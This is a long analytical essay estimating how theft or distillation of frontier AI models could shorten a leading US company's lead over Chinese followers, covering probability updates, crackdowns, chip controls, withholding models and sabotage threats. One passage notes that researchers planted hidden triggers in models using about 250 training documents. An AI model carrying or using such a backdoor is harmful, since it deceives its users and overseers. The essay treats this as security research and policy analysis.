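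In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, Abu Baker (2026) argues that US companies could slow down for a month without risking the lead. According to a reply in the same discussion, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on the ECI, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded six months earlier. On the figures here, Abu Baker is right about a single month, even if the follower steals the model at the worst moment. The argument would fail for a three-month pause, even though such a pause would look safe against a six-month lag.

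An analyst should allow some chance of an interruption even if the leader has no plan to slow down. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. An interruption shortens the lead by less if a rival company takes over as leader, because the follower then has to beat that company instead.

A thief with more compute than the leader could also reach the threshold first. If it progressed 25% faster than the leader, it would do so with any model stolen more than five months before the leader got there. China is unlikely to manage this against a leading US company working at full speed. Parrack puts the US compute advantage over China at about nine to one, so a company with a fifth of US compute would have 1.8 times as much as all of China. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) puts the advantage at seven to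 one, which would still leave that company ahead. But progress depends on the compute each side uses for research. A leader that uses most of its chips to serve customers, or caps its research spending for safety, could have less research compute than a thief that does neither.

Finally, the thief may have advances of its own. Suppose it has a training method that the leader lacks, worth three months of progress, and can apply it during the month of conversion. If it steals a model three months short of the threshold, it reaches the threshold one month later, two months ahead of the leader. Epoch AI considers original innovation the only way a company with little compute could overtake the leader, since copying and distillation mainly help it catch up. It doubts that such companies innovate faster than companies with more compute, which can run more experiments and can also copy published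 methods. A follower that publishes its methods and weights is less likely to have an advance the leader hasn't seen.

### Updating when nobody has detected a theft

The chance of a future theft is only part of the estimate, because the follower may already have a stolen copy. Suppose that a year ago an analyst put the chance of a theft during the coming year at 20%, and thought there was a 50% chance of detecting one. The year has passed without a detection. A theft that nobody detected had a 10% chance of happening, and no theft had an 80% chance, so the probability of theft is now

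$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 11\%$$

It is a coincidence that this equals the chance of a theft in the six-month window. The calculation assumes no false alarms, and the result depends heavily on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detecting a theft | Probability of theft after a year without detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 11% |
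| 90% | 2% |

The leader and the public should use different rows. If the leader notices half of all thefts and discloses 40% of those, outsiders learn of 20%. A leader that has noticed no theft could then put the chance of a past theft at 11%, while outsiders who have heard of none would put it at 17%. In *AI 2027*, a monitoring program detects the transfer as it happens. A leader with defences that good could nearly rule out a past theft, but outsiders could do so only if they knew about the defences and trusted the leader to report any theft it detected.

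The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* finds no way to determine whether DeepSeek stole weights, but considers theft unlikely because there are no secondary indicators of it. It also expects that only the victim would notice a theft. If so, outsiders had little chance of seeing any indicators, and the lack of them should barely change the estimated probability of theft. The conclusion may well be right, but it has to rest mostly on how unlikely theft was before anyone looked for indicators.

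Detection also takes time. Suppose half of all thefts eventually come to light, but never within six months of the theft. A year with no discovered thefts is then evidence against a theft in the first half of the year, but not in the second. The probability of theft falls from 20% to about 16%, and two thirds of what remains belongs to the last six months. Recent thefts are more worrying, because an older copy has lost more of its value.

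A year without a detected theft should only slightly lower an analyst's estimate of the next year's risk. For example, an analyst might think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, which averages 20%. If a theft has a 50% chance of being detected, a year without a detected theft has a 97.5% chance of happening under the low figure and 82.5% under the high one. After such a year, the expected risk for the following year falls only to about 19%.

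### Updating on a sudden rise in scores

A sudden gain by a rival looks like much stronger evidence than silence. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap between US and Chinese models fell to 6% in June 2026, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The Bloomberg analysts attributed the drop to Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, which had topped a ranking for coding by AI agents.

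The first check is whether the gain is larger than the measurement error. Epoch AI's confidence interval for DeepSeek V3.2 ran from 141 to 147 points on the ECI, a range equal to more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. A single new score can move the measured lag by a few months even if the follower has not changed.

Suppose a release cuts the measured lag from seven months to four and the gain is real. Start from the 11% chance that the follower already has a stolen model, and assume that one thief in five would use the model in a public release and the rest would keep it hidden. A release based on a stolen model has an 80% chance of producing a gain this large. Any other release has a 15% chance, through distillation, a better method or a lucky training run. The 15% also applies to a follower with a hidden copy, since its public models come from its ordinary work.

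Testers then find that the new model is very good at some tasks and poor at others. This would be unusual for a copy of the leader's model, so we give this result a 10% chance if the release is based on theft and a 50% chance otherwise.

| | Before the release | After the jump | After testers find uneven skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release is based on a stolen model | 2% | 11% | 2% |
| The follower has a stolen model but hides it | 9% | 8% | 9% |
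| The follower has no stolen model | 89% | 81% | 89% |

The jump raises the total probability of theft from 11% to 19%. The uneven skills bring it back to 11%, but only by making it unlikely that the released model came from a theft. The chance of a hidden copy hardly changes at any stage, because such a copy doesn't affect the released model. Even thorough tests of the released model would therefore fall well short of showing that the follower had stolen nothing.

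The analyst still has to decide how much of the shorter lag will last. In SCSP's chart, the US lead was down to three points in January 2025 but back to nine by November. One reasonable rule is to count only half of a sudden fall until the next release by either side, which would put the ordinary lag at 5.5 months in this example. The analyst should count more of the fall if there is good evidence that the follower has found a new method of its own, and less if the gap narrowed mainly because the leader delayed a release, since the leader's internal models may have kept advancing.

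### What happens when distillation stops

Distillation enters the model only as a change in the ordinary lag when followers gain or lose access to teacher models.

Suppose a crackdown cuts the follower's pace to 80% of the leader's. The lag grows by 0.2 months every month, from seven months to 9.4 after a year. If the leader crosses the threshold at that point and the follower recovers its old pace, the follower crosses 9.4 months later. If it never recovers, it needs 9.4 / 0.8 months, or almost 12. But if the leader crosses three months after the crackdown, the lag has grown to only 7.6 months. Cutting access shortly before a threshold therefore adds little delay unless the follower's slowdown continues afterwards.

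How long the slowdown lasts depends on what can replace the missing data. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Millidge, 2026) argues that Chinese experts could soon write it. If that is right, the slowdown is more likely to be temporary than permanent.

A crackdown could also make theft more attractive. The table assumes an ordinary lag of ten months after a successful crackdown and shows the effect of raising the yearly chance of theft to 30%. The last row adds tighter chip controls. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, fully closing China's access to US chips, models and chipmaking tools would open a lead measured in years, which the table represents as 24 months.

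| | Ordinary lag | Yearly chance of theft | Chance that theft shortens the lag | Average months from leader's crossing to follower's | Chance that the follower crosses within 6 months of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access continues | 7 | 20% | 11% | 6.7 | 9% |
| Access ends | 10 | 20% | 15% | 9.3 | 9% |
| Access ends and theft becomes more likely | 10 | 30% | 23% | 8.9 | 14% |
| Chips and access both end, and theft becomes more likely | 24 | 30% | 50% | 17.7 | 14% |

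Even if the crackdown provokes more attempts at theft, it still delays the follower by more than two months on average. But the chance that the follower crosses the threshold within six months of the leader rises from 9% to 14%. A leader that wants the longest average lead should therefore welcome the crackdown, but one that mainly fears a rival arriving within months should welcome it only if it also improves its own security. The two-year lead is the most exposed, because a theft would still be worthwhile for almost two years.

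Access can also shrink without a crackdown because, as Epoch AI points out, leading companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. The seven-month average comes from years in which followers could usually query the leader's models within a few months. If the leader never sells access to the model that crosses the threshold, followers can't train on its outputs as they approach the threshold themselves, and the ordinary lag there could be longer than the published average.

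A follower could lose other forms of help besides distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer also list smuggled compute, purchased reinforcement learning tasks, espionage, returning employees and the use of US models in research. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned US chips in Thailand. If a follower lost several forms of help at once, adding up a separate estimate for each would probably overstate the effect, because a follower with fewer chips also has less use for distilled data.

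### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where better information would help. The base case is again a seven-month lag, one month of conversion and a 20% yearly chance of theft. The table counts only thefts of models past the threshold.

| Input changed | Chance that theft shortens the lag | Average months from leader's crossing to follower's | Chance that the follower crosses within 3 months of the leader |
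|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 11% | 6.7 | 4% |
| Yearly chance of theft 5% | 3% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Yearly chance of theft 35% | 19% | 6.4 | 7% |
| Yearly chance of theft 60% | 37% | 5.8 | 14% |
| Conversion time half a month | 11% | 6.6 | 5% |
| Conversion time 3 months | 7% | 6.9 | 0% |
| Ordinary lag 4 months | 5% | 3.9 | 4% |
| Ordinary lag 14 months | 21% | 12.5 | 4% |

The average depends almost entirely on the ordinary lag. Even a 60% yearly chance of theft lowers the average by only about a month, while varying the lag across the range Epoch AI has measured changes it by more than eight months. Recent estimates vary less: the Council on Foreign Relations interview gives six to eight months, Freedom Frequency gives six to nine, and Ahmed gives up to nine.

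Doubling or halving the ordinary lag does not change the chance that the follower crosses the threshold within three months of the leader, as long as the lag stays above three months. That chance depends on theft and conversion time. If conversion takes three months, a theft after the leader's crossing cannot produce such an early arrival. Someone whose plans fail only if a rival arrives very soon after the leader should therefore focus on the leader's security and how quickly a thief could run the model, more than on whether the published lag is six months or eight.

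The thief's pace also matters if the estimate includes models stolen before the crossing. If the thief progresses at half the leader's pace, its chance of arriving within three months rises from 4% to 7%, because thefts in the two months before the crossing also count.

None of these inputs affects when the leader will cross the threshold. An estimate of how long from now the follower will cross it also has to include the uncertainty in the leader's date, which may well be the largest source of uncertainty.

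### Greenblatt's argument about DeepSeek

*DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (Greenblatt, 2025) argues that DeepSeek nearly catching up with US companies in January 2025 should barely change estimates of the gap when AI becomes decisive. Many people concluded from DeepSeek's success that this gap would be small, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, already expected that. He thought US companies would have poor security if powerful AI arrived soon, and China would probably steal their models and methods. The strength of China's own developers would then make little difference. He expected the United States to steal from DeepSeek too if it took the lead and stopped publishing its weights.

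Greenblatt gives different odds of theft at three stages of AI capability. An AI that makes the people doing AI research ten times as productive would probably have SL3 security or worse, so a state that cared enough to try could easily steal it. An AI that outperforms the best human experts might have SL4 security, but states would be more aware of its value, and one would probably steal it. Once AI is very superhuman, Greenblatt expects security to be good enough to prevent theft, partly because AI would help to build that security. Rivals that had the same early models would differ mainly in how much compute they had, how long they took to adapt, and how well they used the models, with compute mattering most.

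The model can test the central step. Suppose DeepSeek's success convinced someone that China's ordinary lag was seven months instead of 14. The value of that news depends on the chance of theft:

| Yearly chance of theft | Average months to follower's crossing, ordinary lag 7 | Average months, ordinary lag 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 14 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 5.8 |

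If theft is nearly certain within a year, the news changes the expected gap by little more than a month, and Greenblatt is right. At 20% a year, it changes the gap by almost six months. The argument is therefore valid, but its conclusion holds only if the chance of theft is much higher than the 5% to 35% that seemed defensible for a leader near SL3 in 2027. Greenblatt could reply that this range describes an ordinary year and that theft attempts would multiply once a model could transform research. That is a reasonable expectation, but the whole argument depends on it.

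Greenblatt has some support from security professionals. Dean reports that a workshop poll found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. Even so, a 90% chance over five years equals about 37% a year if the risk is constant, so a theft can be very likely by 2030 and still not happen in the few months when it would matter most.

Greenblatt concedes that a stronger Chinese industry would adapt to a stolen model faster, which weakens the argument. Suppose the strong follower, with its seven-month lag, needs one month to convert the stolen model, and the weak one, with its 14-month lag, needs three. At a 90% yearly chance of theft, the difference between them grows from 1.2 months to three. A strong follower would probably also improve the stolen model faster. So DeepSeek's success was informative even for someone who expected theft, though more about what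 China could do with a stolen model than about how far behind it would be without one.

The argument is consistent with Parrack's view that compute is the real advantage. Parrack also calls the US lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight. At a 20% yearly risk, "illusory" is too strong, because a seven-month lead would survive intact in about eight cases out of ten. But even at that risk, Greenblatt is right that export controls meant to limit what a thief gains have to cover the chips that run models as well as those suited to training them.

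### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count distillation twice, because the measured lag of seven months already includes what Chinese companies have gained from it. An analyst who accepts Anthropic's view that distillation and loopholes in export controls have kept those companies close might subtract five months from the seven and arrive at two. The opposite mistake is to treat 18 months, Chhabra's estimate of what the lead would be without distillation, as the current lead.

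Another error is to count only released models. In the earlier example, counting internal models put the follower ten and a half months behind instead of seven. That lengthens the window for a useful theft from six months to nine and a half, and raises the chance of such a theft from 11% to 16%. An outsider who sees a public model three months short of the threshold should also suspect that the leader has already crossed it and that the window is open.

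Followers hold models back too. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, warns that China runs models that are not public, so outsiders know little about what they can do. If both sides held models back for the same length of time, the delays would cancel out and the lag would return to seven months. Correcting only the leader's date would then make the follower look further behind than it is.

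A third error is to treat each year's risk as independent when estimating the chance of theft over several years. A constant 20% yearly risk gives a 67% chance of at least one theft in five years only if the years are independent, but a company with weak security this year will probably have weak security next year. If the analyst thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, the average for a single year is still 20%, but the five-year chance falls to about 56%. It falls because more of the expected thefts are repeat thefts from a company with weak security, and these don't raise the chance of at least one theft.

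The thief's choices also make the chance of theft in one year depend on what happened the year before. If a state is waiting for a more valuable model, as in *AI 2027*, the absence of a theft in 2027 should raise the estimated chance of one in 2028. If the thief steals the weights and the leader notices, better security lowers the risk for the following year, and the follower, now close behind, has less to gain from a second attempt.

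Waiting has an even larger effect on the main calculation. Suppose a follower has a 40% chance of carrying out one successful theft over several years. If it is equally likely to act in any month, only a small part of that 40% falls in the six months after the leader crosses the threshold, but nearly all of it does if the follower waits for the crossing and can act at once. Assuming a constant yearly risk therefore understates the risk of theft by a patient follower when the lead matters most.

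## Acting on an estimate that can change without warning

A leader that believes it is seven months ahead may plan to use most of those months. If a theft could cut that lead to one month before anyone noticed, the leader should decide in advance which signs would lead it to change its plans, and which precautions are worth taking even without a sign.

### Signs of a stolen model

Governments that track a rival's AI programme mostly watch its chip purchases, data centres and training runs. These signs can reveal the progress of a follower that builds its own models, but if a rival steals a model, its programme could look the same after the theft as before. An analyst can still look for a breach at the leader, new hacking abilities, and unusual demand for chips to run models.

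Evidence of a breach is the most useful because it can arrive before the thief has the model running. The leader might find a large, unexplained data transfer, or learn that an employee copied files before joining a rival. But an intruder can read a company's internal messages without reaching the weights, as a hacker did at OpenAI in 2023. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026), the written version of the April testimony to Congress's commission, mentions a leak of Anthropic's source code that spring. The code included a routine for corrupting models built to copy Anthropic's product. Knowing about the routine may have helped distillers, but nobody can run Claude with the leaked code.

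An increase in attacks on previously unknown software flaws might be a sign that someone has stolen a model that is good at hacking. Lohn describes two other reasons attacks could increase. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can use it to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch, and AI makes this faster. AI also lets attackers try many more approaches with ordinary tools, as one Chinese attacker did using Anthropic's models. If an attack came before the patch, investigators can rule out the patch as its source. They can then compare the flaw with the leader's unpublished list of flaws. A match would suggest a break-in, although two models can find the same flaw independently, and the thief may have taken only the list, not the model.

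A thief that wants to automate research needs thousands of chips to run copies of the stolen model. It might buy them, rent them abroad, or take them from its public services, which would then become slower or more expensive. A popular new product would have the same effects, and a change in export rules could also raise demand. In January 2026, Washington began to review exports of some advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). A wave of orders after that might only mean that sellers had received licences. If the thief wants the model for hacking, which takes few chips, demand may not rise at all.

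None of these signs is strong alone. Suppose that after a year without detecting a theft, the leader still sees an 11% chance that one has happened. A sign that is three times as likely if there was a theft as if there was not raises that chance to 27%. A second sign of the same strength raises it to 53%, but only if the two have separate causes. If the follower's popular new model explains both the demand for chips and the extra attacks, the second sign adds very little.

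### What a false alarm costs

A leader that misses a theft keeps to a schedule that no longer holds, while the thief searches for flaws in software that nobody is hurrying to repair. A leader that acts on a false alarm may cut its safety tests short, accuse an innocent rival or provoke retaliation. Let $F$ be the cost of a response if there was no theft, and $B$ its net benefit if there was. The response is worthwhile when the chance of theft $p$ satisfies

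$$p > \frac{F}{F + B}$$

The costs and benefits in this table are illustrative, in arbitrary units:

| Response | $F$ | $B$ | Chance of theft needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check access logs and replace passwords | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Repair critical software faster | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Shorten safety tests to stay ahead | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Impose sanctions on the suspected thief | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Sabotage the suspected thief's data centres | 200 | 50 | 80% |

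At a starting chance of 11%, the leader should do the first two without waiting for a sign. Even two independent signs only just justify shortening the tests, and they fall well short of justifying sanctions or sabotage.

Sanctions have little benefit here because they can't bring the weights back, and they could provoke damaging retaliation. Just Security, which supports sanctions as a response to distillation, warns that China's most consequential reply would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, since the United States has little capacity of its own to separate heavy rare earths.

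Someone with different values could choose different figures for any of these. A government that thinks a rival's arrival would be catastrophic would set $B$ much higher for every response, and would act on weaker evidence. It should then also raise $F$ for sabotage, because an unprovoked attack on a nuclear-armed state could be catastrophic too.

### Securing the weights

Better security is the only choice that directly lowers the chance of a sudden loss, but it barely lengthens the average gap. In the earlier base case, cutting the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5% added only about 0.2 months. If the stricter rules slowed the leader's research by 10% for a year and the follower kept its pace, the leader would lose 1.2 months, far more than it gained. The tradeoff is still worthwhile for a leader that fears the follower arriving early, because better security cuts the chance that the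 follower crosses the threshold within three months of the leader from 4% to 1%.

This is one reason to doubt that companies will buy enough security on their own, because a commercial race rewards them for their average lead. Lohn proposes federal security standards for large developers, and suggests that before Congress helps companies with energy, water or finance, it should demand assurances that they can protect their technology. A presidential memorandum in June took a softer approach. It directs senior officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency, to work with companies on protocols against the theft and copying of models (Government Executive, 2026).

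Better security logs also allow a leader that finds no theft to be more confident that none occurred, but outsiders benefit only if the leader reports what it finds. Lohn suggests that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might be able to order AI companies to report breaches, as another agency imposed security rules on pipelines and railways. In the earlier example, outsiders learn of 20% of thefts. If a leader noticed half of all thefts, a duty to disclose them would raise that share to 50%.

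### Withholding a model

Withholding a model prevents rivals from distilling it, because they can't query it. But it also gives them another reason to steal it. As Lohn said of Mythos, China would have to steal the model to learn what it can do. A government that has tested a released model may decide it isn't worth stealing, whereas one that has only heard rumours about a withheld model might steal it and be disappointed.

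Lohn was describing the situation in April. Anthropic's help pages now include rules for accounts that use a successor, Mythos 5.2, so at least some outside customers can query a Mythos model. Lohn's argument applies again whenever a company keeps its best model internal.

China's motive to steal a US model may be weaker than it seems. Lohn thinks US companies want the most capable system at any cost, whereas China wants its cheap, freely available models to be used as widely as possible. China's government also distrusts foreign AI. Researchers have planted hidden triggers in models using as few as 250 training documents, so a thief could reasonably worry that a stolen model contained one. Testing the copy before relying on it for anything important would lengthen the conversion time. None of this matters much if the thief uses the model to find software flaws, since it can check each flaw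 separately.

Withholding a model also means that allied governments and researchers can no longer calculate the lag from public scores, and a follower may think it has caught up when it is still far behind. The leader could let a government institute test the model and publish the results. Rivals would then not need to steal the model just to learn about it, but a potential thief would also learn exactly what it was missing. Another compromise is to give selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and as Lohn recommends for models that are good at cybersecurity. The defenders can repair software before rivals have a comparable model, but every extra account gives rivals another way to reach the withheld model.

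Close to a threshold, withholding a model makes sense mainly alongside better security. Otherwise the leader avoids a gradual, visible loss through distillation but runs a higher risk of losing its whole lead at once through weight theft.

### Limiting access and sharing signals

Developers can sell access and still make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"; 许, 2026) describes the methods. Newer accounts can't edit a conversation's history, a technique distillers used to extract hidden reasoning. A filter blocks other attempts to get the reasoning, such as asking for a translation of it, and accounts that keep trying face tighter limits.

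In a test by Anthropic, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the software test SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Showing only summaries therefore makes the student weaker but still useful. With 90% to 99% less data, a campaign the size of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still yield the equivalent of 1.5 to 15 million. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the number of examples that trained R1's students. An analyst should add less to the follower's lag for these defences than the two or three months suggested earlier for a complete loss of access.

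Filters produce false alarms too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that each common method of extracting reasoning also has harmless uses. According to 许, Anthropic's filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. If one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the filter catches 95% of attempts, a million requests would produce 950 correct alarms and up to 999 false ones, so about half the alarms could be false. Blocking a flagged request is reasonable, but naming a company would require many flagged requests and other evidence.

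One developer's defences may also move the problem to another developer. A follower can spread its queries over several companies and cloud services, so that each sees only a fragment. CNAS adds that cloud services may have promised customers not to show their prompts to the model's developer. It recommends that companies share coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, so that they can spot the same campaign without exchanging the text. Companies have been cautious about sharing because of privacy and competition law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that such sharing would probably be legal, but predicts that company lawyers will limit it until the government issues clear guidance.

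In NSTM-4, Kratsios's April memorandum on distillation, the White House promised to share information with US developers, help them coordinate, develop good practice with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The agencies provided some of this information in their September advisory. But Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over distillation.

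Congress is considering H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later (The Lobby, 2026). Just Security suggested that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. The House had passed its version of that bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). But H.R. 8283 was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

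The bill would give the government 180 days to determine who had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. A report to Congress would follow 30 days later, with yearly updates for three years. The government would publish a list of attackers and vote on adding them to the Entity List, and it could freeze their assets. For someone estimating the gap, the most valuable part would be a finding on how much each Chinese developer relies on distillation, which outsiders can't measure now. But the first report would come seven months after enactment, which is as long as the ordinary lag.

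Critics worry about false accusations. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* ("US bill against AI model theft raises concerns and may hinder innovation"), reports objections that the bill relies too much on breaches of companies' terms of service, which vary and can change at any time. The critics also say the list could rest on AI companies' accusations without independent checks, and they want the government to publish a summary of its evidence in each case. Just Security expects the bill to improve on the current situation, in which the companies supply most of the public evidence. Both could be right, but the September advisory got dates and model names wrong, which is a good reason to publish the evidence.

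Lohn doubts that the bill is strong enough. CNAS points out that the Entity List may not stop US companies from selling a listed developer access to their models, because current export rules don't treat such access as a controlled item. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the government regulate that access. In October, two representatives proposed a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that it would have the US standards agency write voluntary guidance for developers.

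All these measures can also make the gap harder to estimate. Anthropic learned about several Chinese companies' training methods because those companies used Claude for the work. If the follower switches to other teacher models, it loses the leader's data, but the leader also loses that view of the follower's progress.

### Restricting chips

Chip controls limit how much the follower can do with anything it takes, so they are useful even when security fails. They help mainly against uses that need many chips, such as automating research.

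Companies and smugglers are getting around the controls. Just Security describes Chinese developers renting US chips through cloud services in other countries and carrying their training data to data centres in South-East Asia. Some blacklisted companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Lohn adds that smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, and that the agency responsible for stopping them is underfunded.

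Smuggled and rented chips also make the follower's compute harder to count, so tighter controls could reduce that compute while making estimates of it less accurate. Some members of Congress want chips to report their location, which would help with the count but would not show whether a chip was running a stolen model or an ordinary chatbot.

### Spending a lead on safety work

Supporters of these measures often defend them as a way to gain time. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that each month the US keeps its progress from rivals is a month to build safeguards. That is true only if the leader uses the month for safeguards and the lead still exists.

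Suppose the leader plans six months of safety work after it crosses the threshold, with the follower usually seven months behind. On the earlier figures, the follower has a 9% chance of crossing before the work is finished if the yearly risk of theft is 20%, and a 32% chance if it is 60%. The chances of it crossing in the first three months are only 4% and 14%, respectively. The leader should therefore do the most valuable work first and divide the programme into parts that are useful even if later ones aren't finished in time.

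Repairing widely used software protects people no matter who runs the model, whereas filters on the leader's own service don't restrict a stolen copy. Lohn points out that AI can help write the repairs, but installing them is harder because some systems can't easily shut down and repairs occasionally crash computers. So the leader should start this work before it crosses the threshold, using the best model it has.

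Representative Pat Harrigan, the bill's other sponsor, told Johnson that rivals may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind, copying US models for 5% to 10% of the cost and saving their resources to overtake later. If so, the measured lag reflects a decision and could shrink quickly when the leader slowed down. Harrigan offers no direct evidence, and a shortage of chips explains the lag more simply. Lohn's testimony gives his idea limited support, though. By April, China had not bought any of the US chips that Washington had recently made available, apparently because it preferred to build up its own industry even if that meant shortages.

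A leader that wants to slow down should recheck the gap every month or so instead of relying on its first estimate. It should also decide beforehand what it would do if it confirmed a theft halfway through the slowdown. Otherwise it will have to choose between finishing the work and staying ahead when it has the least time to think.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Some governments may prefer to stop a rival from reaching the threshold. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. The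 threat of sabotage should discourage all states from trying.

A government that makes such a threat needs to know which project is close to the threshold, and theft can make its answer wrong. Suppose a government sabotages the leader's data centres and sets it back four months, but another rival has just stolen the leader's best model. As in the earlier example of a four-month pause, that rival would be a month ahead by the time the leader recovered. The sabotage would have changed which project reached the threshold first, but wouldn't have stopped either from reaching it. If the stolen model was already past the threshold, the sabotage would be too late even to delay the capability it was meant to prevent.

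The threat also depends on rivals being able to see the leader's progress. If the leader keeps its best model internal, a rival might attack too late, or attack a project that was still far from the threshold.

Defenders of the strategy can reply that, besides threats, *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for strong protection of weights and close control of chips, partly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. These measures would make hidden copies less common. But good security in 2027 is unlikely, so a government may have to decide whether to carry out a threat while weights are still fairly easy to steal.

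A government could also threaten anyone who uses a model past the threshold, whoever built it. In principle, this covers a thief. The threat works reasonably well for automating research, which takes many chips that an intelligence agency may be able to find. It works poorly for hacking, so the government would still need another defence against that.

Another reply is that theft can remove the reason for sabotage. If the state making the threat has stolen the leader's model, it has less to fear from the leader's head start and may see no need to attack. A third country, however, would then face two projects near the threshold and might know about only one.

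Before carrying out a threat, a government should estimate the chance that someone else already has a copy, and compare what the attack would achieve if so and if not. With an 11% chance of a hidden copy, stopping the leader would usually still delay the first crossing. If new evidence raised that chance to 53%, the same attack would more likely than not leave another project with the model.
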